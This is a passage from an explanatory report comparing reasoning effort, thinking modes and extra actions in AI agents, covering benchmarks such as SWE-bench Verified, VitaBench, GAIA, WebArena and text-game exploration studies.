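| None to Low | Slightly higher | −1.48 million | – |
| Low to High | 69.7% to 78.4% | +0.99 million | 69% |
| High to Max | No measurable gain | +0.80 million | 81% |

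In total, the model used about half a million more tokens with reasoning off than with it set to High, and got worse results.

From Low to High, 27% of the added tokens went to tasks that changed from failure to success, compared with 12% from High to Max. On tasks that the model solved at both High and Max, Max cost 1.62 times as much as High. A language-model judge rated 66% of the reasoning at Max as useful, which suggests that the extra reasoning wasn't simply filler, even when it didn't change the result.

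The lack of gain above High is specific to these tasks. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large data-analysis workflows, Kimi K3 scores 12.5 at low effort, 22.6 at high and 28.4 at the maximum. Easier benchmarks leave less room for improvement at the highest setting.

A model can also fail tasks at a higher reasoning setting that it solves at a lower one. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task was run only once, so chance could explain the drop. They also tested a policy of starting at the lowest reasoning level and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt failed an outside check. For every model and benchmark, this policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, but it only works where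 a reliable check exists.

Low effort doesn't always save tokens either. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used between 1,580 and 1,686 tokens per solved task at every effort level. More effort raised the average number of tasks it completed in a series of five from 3.4 to 5 and reduced its failed searches.

### Why the model wrote more with reasoning off

On τ²-bench's retail tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 produced about 12 times as much visible output with reasoning effort set to None as at Low. The extra output is unlikely to come from more actions, because the number of turns barely changed with effort on τ²-bench and rose with effort on SWE-bench Verified. The model must have written far more in each turn.

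Zeng and colleagues don't explain the twelvefold figure directly, but it seems that when the model had no separate place to reason, it worked through the tool results in its replies instead. Interpret's share of the visible output was highest at None and dropped on all five task sets at Low. The unofficial setting may also have made the output less orderly, since a larger share of the visible text was waste at None than at any level with reasoning on.

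The comparison between None and Low is therefore largely between reasoning in the replies and reasoning in the channel that Moonshot trained the model to use. This makes the small improvement from None to Low a poor measure of how much reasoning helps.

GPT-5.6 Luna made up for the missing reasoning differently, by taking about four times as many steps. Each call resends the whole history, so the run with reasoning effort set to "none" cost 4.58 times as much as the run at low effort, even though it produced no reasoning tokens.

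### Deleting the reasoning

A separate experiment tested more directly whether Kimi K3 needed its reasoning. At each turn, the model reasoned, the researchers deleted some or all of that text, and the model then generated its reply and tool call from what remained. The shortened reasoning also replaced the original in the prompt for later turns. In the partial version, a judge could select for deletion only padding and passages that repeated parts of the prompt.

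| Deleted | SWE-bench Verified: reasoning removed | Solved | MCP-Atlas: reasoning removed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding | 41% | 89.5% | 46% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 100% | 73.0% | 100% | 56.0% |

Removing nearly half of the model's reasoning made little difference to the results, but removing all of it lowered its score by 16 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9 on MCP-Atlas. Without reasoning, the model still fixed almost three in four bugs.

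Some of that loss may come from a weakness particular to Kimi K3. Moonshot AI warns in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that output may become "highly unstable" if a harness fails to send back all the earlier reasoning. Deleting all the reasoning creates this condition, but so do the partial deletions, which did no harm on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that most of the drop came from losing useful content.

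The researchers also tested how earlier reasoning affects the next action. From a point in the middle of a run, they generated the next turn 16 times with the earlier reasoning and 16 times without it. Removing all the earlier reasoning detectably changed the agent's choice of action at 25.0% of the sampled turns on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas. At most points, the next action was much the same without it, presumably because the task and the tool results were still in the prompt. However, a sample of 16 would miss small shifts.

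When the researchers removed only the text the judge had marked as waste, they detected a shift at 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified. Their test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so this rate is no more than chance would produce.

### The same model in other harnesses

Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi K3 in different harnesses at the same effort level. On the same tasks, the model produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. For comparison, raising the effort from Low to Max had multiplied its reasoning by 6.6. If two studies report different amounts of reasoning for the same model at the same setting, the harness alone could explain the difference.

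The harness also changed the agent's actions. Between harnesses, the share of visible output spent on Recover differed by about 20 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, and the share spent on Retrieve differed by more than 10 points on MCP-Atlas.

Some of these differences came from faults in the harnesses. Three of them (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Moonshot's own Kimi Code CLI) started the agent in the wrong Python environment on SWE-bench Verified, so imports failed and the agent kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call.

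In every harness, Kimi K3 tended to write out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix on SWE-bench Verified, and later abandon it. It hardly ever did this on MCP-Atlas. The model had apparently seen some of the well-known SWE-bench projects in training, and it began from its memory of the code even though it could read the code itself.

Average turn counts can also depend on a small number of runs. On MCP-Atlas, about 10% of the runs in the OpenHands harness went on far too long and accounted for 73% of the harness's turns.

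## Thinking and non-thinking agents in service tasks, web research and radiotherapy planning

A coding agent can explore a repository before it acts. An agent that books a hotel, answers a research question or plans a radiation treatment has other things to look at, and in some cases nothing. Researchers have compared agents with and without reasoning, which many developers call thinking, on all three kinds of work. For the service and research tasks, they switched thinking on and off in the same models, but the radiotherapy study compared two different models.

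### Service tasks with thinking on and off

*VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, tests agents on food delivery, restaurant and shop services, and travel bookings. GPT-4.1 plays a customer who reveals the details of a request a few at a time. The customer might want vegetarian food from a restaurant within 500 metres, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement. The benchmark has 300 tasks that stay within one area and 100 harder ones that combine several. Half of the 66 tools only read data. The design of the tools also encourages the agent to look before it acts. For example, it is supposed to fetch an order's details before changing the order.

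Meituan's researchers ran every model four times on each task and tested five of the models with thinking both on and off. The table shows these five models' average results over all 400 tasks, in percent, with thinking off before the arrow and on after it. Pass@4 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the four runs, and pass^4 is the share solved in all four.

| Model | Average success | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
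|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.1 → 40.3 | 67.5 → 67.8 | 11.5 → 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.9 → 37.4 | 61.3 → 66.0 | 9.5 → 12.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 33.6 → 37.2 | 61.5 → 65.0 | 9.0 → 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.5 → 19.7 | 43.0 → 43.0 | 2.8 → 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.2 → 15.4 | 26.8 → 38.8 | 1.3 → 2.0 |

Thinking raised pass^4 for all five models, but by at most about three percentage points. On the 100 combined tasks, Claude Opus 4.1's average rose from 21.8% to 29.0% with thinking, the largest gain of any pair, but the number of tasks it solved on every attempt rose only from three to six. GPT-5's average rose far more, from 4.0% at minimal effort to 22.8% at high effort. Minimal effort still allows some reasoning, so this is a comparison of effort levels, like most of the Kimi K3 results. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

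Each pair used the same model, tools and tasks, so these comparisons come close to changing only the reasoning. But pass^4 also reflects inconsistency in the grader and the simulated customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the runs and reached the right verdict for 95% of tasks in a sample that humans had also graded. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of good runs at random, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^4 of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The simulated customer also made mistakes, which accounted for 9.2% of the unmet requirements in an analysis of failures by Claude Opus 4.1. This probably lowers pass^4 in both modes.

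The evidence on the number of turns is weaker. *VitaBench* reports an average of 61.1 turns for thinking models and 69.9 for non-thinking models. It attributes the difference to thinking agents planning better and asking more precise questions. But the two groups contain different models. For example, OpenAI's o3 is only in the thinking group, and GPT-4.1 is only in the non-thinking group. The turn counts also seem to cover only some of the models, because the success rates reported with them (23.8% for thinking and 17.9% for non-thinking) are higher than the averages for all the models in each group (19.7% and 13.8%).

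### Consistency or only a higher average

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, kept the same services but made the requests vaguer. The agent has to work out what each of 56 invented users likes from records of their past conversations and orders. There are 819 tasks, again with four runs each, and seven models ran in both modes. These are the results, in percent, when the agent could see the user's full history:

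| Model | Average success | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6 → 47.2 | 65.2 → 64.9 | 26.7 → 29.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 42.8 → 47.4 | 64.9 → 68.3 | 21.8 → 27.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 42.0 → 39.4 | 65.4 → 58.7 | 20.4 → 21.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.8 → 29.3 | 63.2 → 53.3 | 14.7 → 9.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 34.2 → 35.9 | 61.2 → 61.2 | 11.3 → 11.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 32.6 → 37.3 | 51.2 → 59.9 | 17.1 → 17.6 |
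| GLM-4.5 | 30.7 → 36.4 | 52.9 → 62.3 | 12.7 → 15.6 |

Thinking raised the average for five models and lowered it for two. Kimi K2.6 lost 8.5 points, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that their harness didn't send the model's earlier reasoning back to it, a fault Moonshot AI warns about for the later Kimi K3.

An agent that solves more tasks will usually solve more of them every time, so a rise in pass^4 doesn't prove that the agent became more consistent. It helps to sort the tasks into those that the agent always solved, sometimes solved and never solved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking always solved 26.7% of tasks. It solved 65.2% at least once, so it sometimes solved 65.2 − 26.7 = 38.5% and never solved 100 − 65.2 = 34.8%. Here is the same calculation for three of the models:

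| Model | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.7 → 29.5 | 38.5 → 35.4 | 34.8 → 35.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.1 → 17.6 | 34.1 → 42.3 | 48.8 → 40.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 20.4 → 21.3 | 45.0 → 37.4 | 34.6 → 41.3 |

With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve about as many tasks as with it off, but it solved more of them on every attempt. Doubao-Seed-1.6's average rose more, by 4.7 points compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6, but hardly any of that gain came from greater consistency. Thinking let Doubao-Seed-1.6 solve many tasks that it had never solved without thinking, but only on some attempts. GLM-5.1 became more consistent mainly by failing the same tasks every time, so its average fell even though its pass^4 rose slightly.

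DeepSeek's gain in pass^4 amounts to about 23 tasks, few enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two kinds of memory in place of the full history. In one, the agent kept its own summary of the user's preferences, and in the other, software retrieved the old records most similar to the request. Thinking again raised DeepSeek's pass^4, by 4.8 and 2.4 points, while its pass@4 stayed level or fell. GLM-4.6's pass^4 also rose in all three setups, though by no more than 2.3 points, while Kimi K2.6's fell in all three. The other four models had mixed results. Across all seven models and three setups, thinking raised pass^4 in 12 of 21 comparisons, so an operator who wants a consistent agent would have to measure the effect for the particular model and setup.

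Chen and colleagues report that thinking didn't consistently reduce the number of turns, whereas the first benchmark suggested a reduction. They plot the turn counts but don't give the numbers.

Some of the tasks test whether an agent looks before it acts. In one, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee for a meeting without saying when it is, so the agent should ask. On these tasks, Claude models averaged 27.4%, compared with 46.0% on the ordinary tasks, and DeepSeek models averaged 27.8%, compared with 44.1%. All the Claude models ran with thinking on, so thinking evidently doesn't stop an agent from acting on incomplete information. The prompt may have contributed, since it tells agents not to question users excessively about things already in the users' records.

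### Thinking in the planner or throughout

An agent can also consist of several parts, and a developer can switch thinking on in only some of them. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and several steps of research. In their agent, a planner chooses each step and calls three helpers: one searches the web, one writes and runs code, and one stores notes in a "mind map". The planner and helpers all run on the same Qwen3 model, with different prompts.

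The researchers tried no thinking, thinking in the planner only, and thinking in every part ("full thinking"). They kept the tools the same, so here too little besides the reasoning differed. The table shows how many of 165 questions each version answered correctly.

| Model | No thinking | Planner only | Full thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B-Instruct | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| 4B | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| 8B | 17 | 21 | 27 |
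| 14B | 29 | 32 | 34 |
| 32B | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Total out of 825 | 137 | 135 | 140 |

Only the results for the smallest models support Żywot and colleagues' conclusion that full thinking often makes an agent worse and that planner-only thinking can help. Planner-only thinking beat full thinking for both 4B models, but it was the best of the three settings only for 4B-Instruct, which Alibaba tuned to follow instructions. Full thinking was best at 8B and 14B, and no thinking was best at 32B. The totals for the three settings are practically equal. The scores appear to come from one run per question, so they don't measure consistency, and a difference of three or four questions could easily be due to chance.

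On GAIA's middle level of difficulty, the plain 4B model answered 14 of 86 questions without thinking and 3 with full thinking, a difference too large to dismiss. These questions often require the agent to find facts, calculate a result from them and give it in a particular format, and full thinking could disrupt any of those steps.

One problem with full thinking was that the agent skipped a tool call it needed. The 4B agent had to name the two countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, whose capitals are furthest apart. Without thinking, it looked up the locations and ran code to compare the distances. With full thinking, it did one search, calculated nothing and gave the wrong pair. Another question asked for the person who, in April 1977, was prime minister of the first place named in the Book of Esther. Without thinking, the 32B agent searched for the place, then for India's prime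 minister on that date. With full thinking, it left out the second search and answered for the wrong country.

Full thinking could also lead to far too many calls. The 32B agent had to identify a book in a museum photograph and name the military unit that its author joined in 1813. Without thinking, it needed three searches to find the author, Carl von Clausewitz, and his unit. With full thinking, it fixed on Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, and searched for the unit that Prince had joined in 1813. It reached the limit of 15 tool calls without giving an answer. In both thinking settings, agents of every size made more tool calls in total than without thinking, but they weren't reliably more accurate.

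In a third case, the 8B agent failed to answer in the required format when it used full thinking. The task was to give the country code of the team with the fewest athletes at the 1928 Olympics. Without thinking, the agent searched once and answered "CUB". With full thinking, it made six searches and nine calls to the mind map, many of them repeats, and then answered with a heading about countries with one athlete.

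This case suggests why thinking in the planner alone might work better. A helper that thinks tends to return long, structured notes, and if the planner can't easily find the fact it needs in them, it asks again. Thinking in the planner can help it break up the question and keep track of the form the answer should take, without making every reply longer. In one question, 4B-Instruct had to give a difference between penguin populations in tens of thousands. It made two searches in either setting but got the scale right only with planner thinking.

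Agents without thinking also skipped tools and got stuck. The 8B agent guessed the number of links between two Wikipedia pages without calling any tool, and was wrong. With full thinking, it called all three helpers and answered correctly, although the code it had requested returned nothing. In an example from the later version of the paper, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a non-thinking planner called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row. With thinking on, the planner found the answer with one web search.

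The later version also reports that, with a redesigned harness, thinking in the planner had the opposite effect. It roughly halved turns and tool calls, because better planning made corrective steps unnecessary, and added only 0.6 seconds to the average query. Thinking in the helpers left tool calls about the same and added 6.1 seconds. Thinking can therefore make an agent more or less active depending on the harness, even within one family of models.

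### Checks counted in written reasoning

Radiosurgery treats a brain tumour with one large, precisely shaped dose of radiation. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) had two agents plan treatments for 41 patients whom their hospital had already treated. One agent ran on the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the other on Meta's non-reasoning model Llama 3.1-70B. The agents shared a harness, but their models differ in developer, size and training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge.

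Planning software shapes the dose according to a list of objectives, each with a priority number, and the agent could only change those numbers. The prompts in the study's supplement show that the agent automatically received the results of up to three earlier attempts. After each proposal, the harness calculated the new dose, stopping when the plan met every goal or after ten rounds. The agent therefore never had to decide whether to inspect the results before acting.

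Both agents produced acceptable plans. The median share of the target that received the prescribed dose was 96.8% in QwQ's plans, 96.2% in Llama's and 96.5% in those made by human staff. QwQ's plans didn't differ significantly from the human ones on any of the four main measures of quality. They gave a lower dose than the human plans to the right inner ear, though not the left, and the researchers can't explain why. A physicist sent back plans in which the dose didn't fit the tumour's shape closely enough. Both agents improved these, and QwQ came closer to the human standard. Nusrat and colleagues tested QwQ against the human planners, and each agent before and after this feedback, but they report no significance test comparing the two agents.

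They also searched the agents' text for words and phrases that suggest careful thought:

| Category | Examples of the wording | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the problem | "first", "next" | 537 | 0 |
| Verification | "would exceed", "checking whether" | 457 | 0 |
| Self-correction | "instead", "reverting" | 735 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | "greater than", "fraction" | 1,162 | 49 |
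| Weighing trade-offs | "balance", "at the cost of" | 609 | 7 |
| Predicting results | "will cause", "expected to" | 1,888 | 58 |

These are counts of what the models wrote. A "verification" here is a passage in which QwQ considered whether a change would break a dose limit. The actual check came from the planning software, which calculated the dose after every proposal from either agent. The 457 instances therefore don't show that QwQ checked its work against the environment more often than Llama did. (The labels for Kimi K3's reasoning text need the same caution.)

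A model that writes little will also score near zero on such a count. The prompt asked for only a short rationale, and for a few sentences in the refinement step. QwQ also wrote a long chain of thought, which gave it many more chances to use the listed words. Llama could keep a plan within the dose limits without writing anything about them. A rate per thousand words would be the fair comparison, but the researchers don't report one.

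Length may not explain the whole gap. QwQ's total is about 47 times Llama's, but QwQ took only about three times as long per plan. Even if QwQ generates text faster because it is smaller, it probably didn't write 47 times as much. The rest of the gap could reflect how the models approached the task, or only what they put into words. Common words such as "instead" are also poor evidence of self-correction. The researchers checked a random 10% of the classifications by hand but don't say how many were right.

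The largest category, predicting results, resembles the reliance on imagined results that Cuadron and colleagues criticized in coding agents. In the radiosurgery harness, though, a prediction couldn't replace the real result, because the next prompt always contained the calculated dose.

Format errors are better evidence about reliability, since they don't depend on a choice of keywords. The harness needed each set of priority numbers in JSON, a structured text format, and an error meant it couldn't read the output. QwQ made 25 errors and Llama made 122, with medians of 0 and 3 per patient. QwQ's reasoning may not be the cause, though, because QwQ is also the newer model and may have been trained more on structured output. In the GAIA study, which used the same model with and without thinking, thinking sometimes made the format of the answer worse.

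## Spending the budget on actions instead of thought

A developer who has more tokens to spend per task can let an agent think longer before each action or let it take more actions. Several researchers favour more actions, because an agent can get new information only by acting. The evidence supports them on tasks such as web browsing, where the agent needs facts it doesn't already have. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, where one study found that the best agents thought longer and called tools less.

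### What thinking can't supply

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives a more precise version of Cuadron and colleagues' point that reasoning can only draw on what is already in the model's weights and prompt. Sampling many answers and picking one has the same limit. If the price of a hotel room is in neither the weights nor the prompt, the agent can't get it by thinking longer, but it can find it by opening the hotel's page.

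The formal version uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, X everything the model starts with, and T the thoughts it derives from X. Then

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The thoughts can't tell you more about the answer than the starting material does. A tool result comes from outside X, so it can.

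Li and Shi acknowledge that the theorem limits information, not the quality of the answer. The question "What is 4,817 × 2,963?" already determines its answer, but a model that works through the multiplication is more likely to get it right than one that guesses. Thinking can therefore help a great deal without adding information in this sense.

They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, giving each method the same token budget. Thinking longer and sampling more programs both stopped helping after a point. Sampling solved only 86.7% of the tasks, even when a perfect selector chose among the programs. An agent that ran tests and revised its code solved every task in all three repeats. However, the same tests determined the score, and the agent saw the expected output whenever it failed one. An agent without access to the scoring tests, as on SWE-bench Verified, would probably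 gain less.

### Making a web agent keep going

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) compared extra steps with extra thought in web agents, using 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, a map and other sites. Most tasks need about six steps, and the agent could take up to 30. The agent ran on Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model from Google, and was prompted to write some reasoning before each action. The written reasoning raised success from 14.76% to 23.81%, a larger gain than from any of the prompting methods below.

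To get more steps, the researchers waited until the agent submitted its answer, then told it to check the page, think again and continue if it hadn't finished. To get more thought, they made it continue reasoning before each action, with prompts such as "Wait, let me think deeper." They also tried sampling several possible actions at each step and taking the most common one. These are the results when they applied each method once, averaged over three runs:

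| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 23.81% |
| More thought before each action | 24.81% |
| Voting on each action | 25.03% |
| Checking again at the end | 26.14% |
| Checking again and more thought | 26.33% |
| Checking again and voting | 27.36% |

Checking again beat more thought by less than one task, which is worth 1.6 percentage points. The gap widened somewhat when the researchers repeated the prompts. With the same number of tokens, repeated checking reached at least 28%, while extra thought levelled off at about 26%, still a difference of only one or two tasks. Shen and colleagues conclude that combining the methods doesn't produce additive gains, but checking again and voting together gained 3.55 points, exactly the sum of their separate gains.

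More checks made the runs longer and raised success on most of the sites. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after a check, compared with 15% after being told to think more. But a check doesn't always bring in new information. In one case, the agent reconsidered a driving time of 30 minutes, judged it plausible and resubmitted it. In another, it realized that the task was to change an address, not just find it on the page. It already had the page, so thinking again may have helped as much as looking again. Too many checks could also lead the agent to abandon a correct answer, which may be why success fell on the map tasks.

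The comparison is also a weak test of reasoning models because Gemma had no training in long reasoning. When the researchers made it think more, it mostly reordered its subtasks. A model trained to reason might use the same tokens better.

### Training an agent to take longer runs

Shen and colleagues then trained agents to decide when to continue. In each round of training, the agent attempted a batch of tasks, a judge model picked out the successful runs, and the agent trained on the actions in those runs. The step limit was hard to choose. Agents trained with a limit of 5 steps often stopped too early, even when they later had 30 available. With a limit of 20, the successful runs included more aimless actions, such as going back or trying random links, and the agent learned to repeat them.

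Test-Time Interaction (TTI) starts training with a low limit on steps and raises it. In the pilot, the limit was 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from then on. The agent trained this way solved 32.25% of the 62 tasks, compared with 29.50% when the limit rose by one step per round. The main experiments used a similar schedule on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites. Every agent could take 30 steps when tested.

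| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Always 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Always 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 (TTI) | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With TTI, runs first became shorter, then longer as the step limit rose, and the agent wrote less reasoning per step. With a fixed limit of 10 steps, runs kept getting shorter. With a fixed limit of 30, they became much longer, but the agent did worse on WebVoyager than it had before training. Extra steps therefore helped only when the agent had first learned to use a few well.

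In one recipe search, the agent used its longer run to try other recipes when the first ones failed. It needed the baking temperature for an apple pie with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews. The first recipe had a pop-up it couldn't close and the second gave no temperature, so it returned to the list and found a third that met every condition. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe. But reasoning less at each step may also have led to mistakes. When asked for a GitHub project created in 2022, the agent wrote that the one it had found dated from 2021, then submitted it anyway. The researchers suggest that more deliberate reasoning at each step could prevent such errors.

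Later evidence also suggests that making agents continue has limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to stop, the researchers told it to keep working until its history reached a set length. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some never improved steadily. Qwen3-235B improved reliably on search tasks up to about 112,000 tokens of history but not beyond. Feedback from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised an agent's scores, but they still levelled off.

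### When the best agents made fewer calls

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used several versions of reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to solve problems with a code interpreter, which runs short programs. They recorded how long the models thought and how often they called the interpreter.

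The trained models fell into two modes, which the researchers call reactive and deliberative. Reactive models thought briefly and called tools often, while deliberative models thought longer before each call and made fewer calls. The strongest models were consistently deliberative, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. The reactive models had much lower success rates. A call counted as successful if it executed correctly, whether or not its result was useful.

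The researchers observed these modes but did not control them. The models also differed in starting ability and training method, either of which could have produced both the deliberate style and the higher scores. A weak model may call a tool repeatedly because its programs keep failing. The reward also included a bonus for each tool call, up to a cap, which could have encouraged some unnecessary calls.

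Yu and colleagues also applied the same training to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model. It did well from the start but hardly used the interpreter, and its tool calls fell to nearly zero as training continued, despite the bonus. This fits the 2025 claim that reasoning models neglect feedback, though a model that can solve the problems unaided gains little from calling the tool. When the researchers trained it on examples of tool use beforehand, it used the interpreter but ended up only about as good as the model that started without reasoning training.

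### Why both results can hold

The most likely explanation is that an agent has to visit a web page to know what is on it, whereas a code interpreter mostly does calculations that a good enough reasoner could do itself.

The tasks largely fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues asked agents for recipes, prices and other details from websites. Yu and colleagues used competition mathematics problems from AIME, difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it. Yu and colleagues also note that reasoning models use search engines when a question goes beyond what they know, although their evidence comes from earlier studies.

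Results within the two web and coding studies also suggest that extra actions help more when the model lacks the information it needs. TTI helped most on information-heavy sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, it raised the success rate from the untrained model's 25.7% to 57.1%. On GitHub, whose terms and features the model already knew well, success fell from 54.8% to 45.2% because the agent sometimes left to search the web when it could have used the site's own filters. Li and Shi tested search on research questions about well-documented facts, but Claude Sonnet 4 got 98% of the facts right without it, so search could add almost nothing.

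The scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model are harder to fit:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, without tools | 63.3% | 47.4% | 52.0% | 35.1% |
| Before training, with tools | 17.9% | 16.3% | 44.3% | 23.0% |
| After training, with tools | 72.6% | 70.0% | 58.5% | 26.8% |

Before training, access to tools made the model much worse, so tools can hurt a model that hasn't learned to use them. After training, the model with tools beat its original tool-free score on mathematics, by 22.6 points on AIME 2025. The tools may have helped even though the problems contained all the necessary information, but the training could also have improved the model's reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model with tools still scored below the untrained model without them, even though running a program is a good way to find its bugs.

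Whether the answer follows from the prompt matters, but so do how reliably the model can work it out and whether the tool would reveal a mistake. Li and Shi found that adding a linter, which checks code without running it, did no better than having the model reread its code, because the bugs appeared only when the program ran. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by training one model with the same method on both web browsing and mathematics.

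### Finishing the task without learning the surroundings

Even where an agent needs outside information, more actions help only if it learns from them. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, test this with Task2Quiz, in which an agent attempts tasks in a text-based game and then answers questions about the game world. The agent moves between rooms, opens containers and unlocks doors. The researchers choose tasks that together require it to visit every reachable room and use the important objects.

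The questions ask where objects are, which rooms connect and in what direction, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked. If the agent's actions could not have revealed a fact, the correct reply is "non-answerable". There are 30 game worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. These are the percentages each model got right with its full history available:

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Locations | Object states |
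|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69 | 50 | 63 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64 | 54 | 68 | 28 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61 | 52 | 63 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 59 | 63 | 44 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest overall quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest and had the highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks is a poor guide to what an agent knows. But an agent that explores less faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable", and it scores a point for each one it answers that way. Qwen3-32B's lead may come partly from correctly identifying questions it had not seen enough to answer.

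The researchers also blame a lack of exploration for the low scores on object states, since an agent learns that a box is locked only by trying to open it. Their own breakdown makes this less certain, because the models also did badly on object-state questions that they had enough evidence to answer, and more exploration wouldn't fix those errors.

Memory systems that store selected information from earlier steps didn't solve the problem. The three models tested with them had task completion rates 7 to 22 percentage points lower with every system than with the full history. One system, A-MEM, slightly improved quiz scores, by 0.3 points for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Qwen.

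### Exploring before the task

In the Explore-then-Act method from *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a fixed budget of steps for exploring before it knows its task. It then writes a summary of what it found and receives the task with that summary in its prompt.

The researchers used three text-based worlds: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). To measure exploration, they listed the places, objects and possible actions in each world and calculated the share that each explorer discovered in up to 100 steps. They then gave each explorer's summary to the same Qwen3-4B agent and compared its success with and without the summary.

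| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Summaries from the small models did more harm than good, while those from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, helped substantially. The number of steps doesn't account for the difference, since in ScienceWorld Llama averaged 97.5 steps and discovered 33.7% of the items, while Claude averaged 97.8 steps and discovered 89.3%.

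Reinforcement learning on tasks alone made both Qwen models explore less. In one bedroom, the task-trained agent looked around once and declared itself done. Ye and colleagues therefore trained with five task runs for every exploration run, and rewarded exploration runs for the share of items they discovered. In the same room, the resulting agent took 49 steps and discovered 87% of the items. It also learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

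This table shows average task success across the three worlds, with each model doing its own exploring:

| Model and training | Started the task at once | Explored first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training helped even when the agent had no separate time to explore. Exploring first added a little over two points more, but it also took extra steps, so this isn't an equal-budget comparison. Among failed runs in which the agent started the task at once, mixed training cut the rate of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9% and raised the rate of recovery from errors from zero to 20.1%. Agents trained this way also coped better when the researchers moved objects, changed how the objects worked or added similar-looking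 ones.

A small exploration budget can be worse than none. In ALFWorld, a summary based on only 10 steps lowered the Qwen3-4B agent's success, even when the explorer had received mixed training. Larger budgets may not be practical outside a game because, as Ye and colleagues note, many real environments are too big to explore fully in advance. In those environments, an agent would have to know its task before deciding what to explore.

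## Exploration when there is no code to read: games and laboratory design

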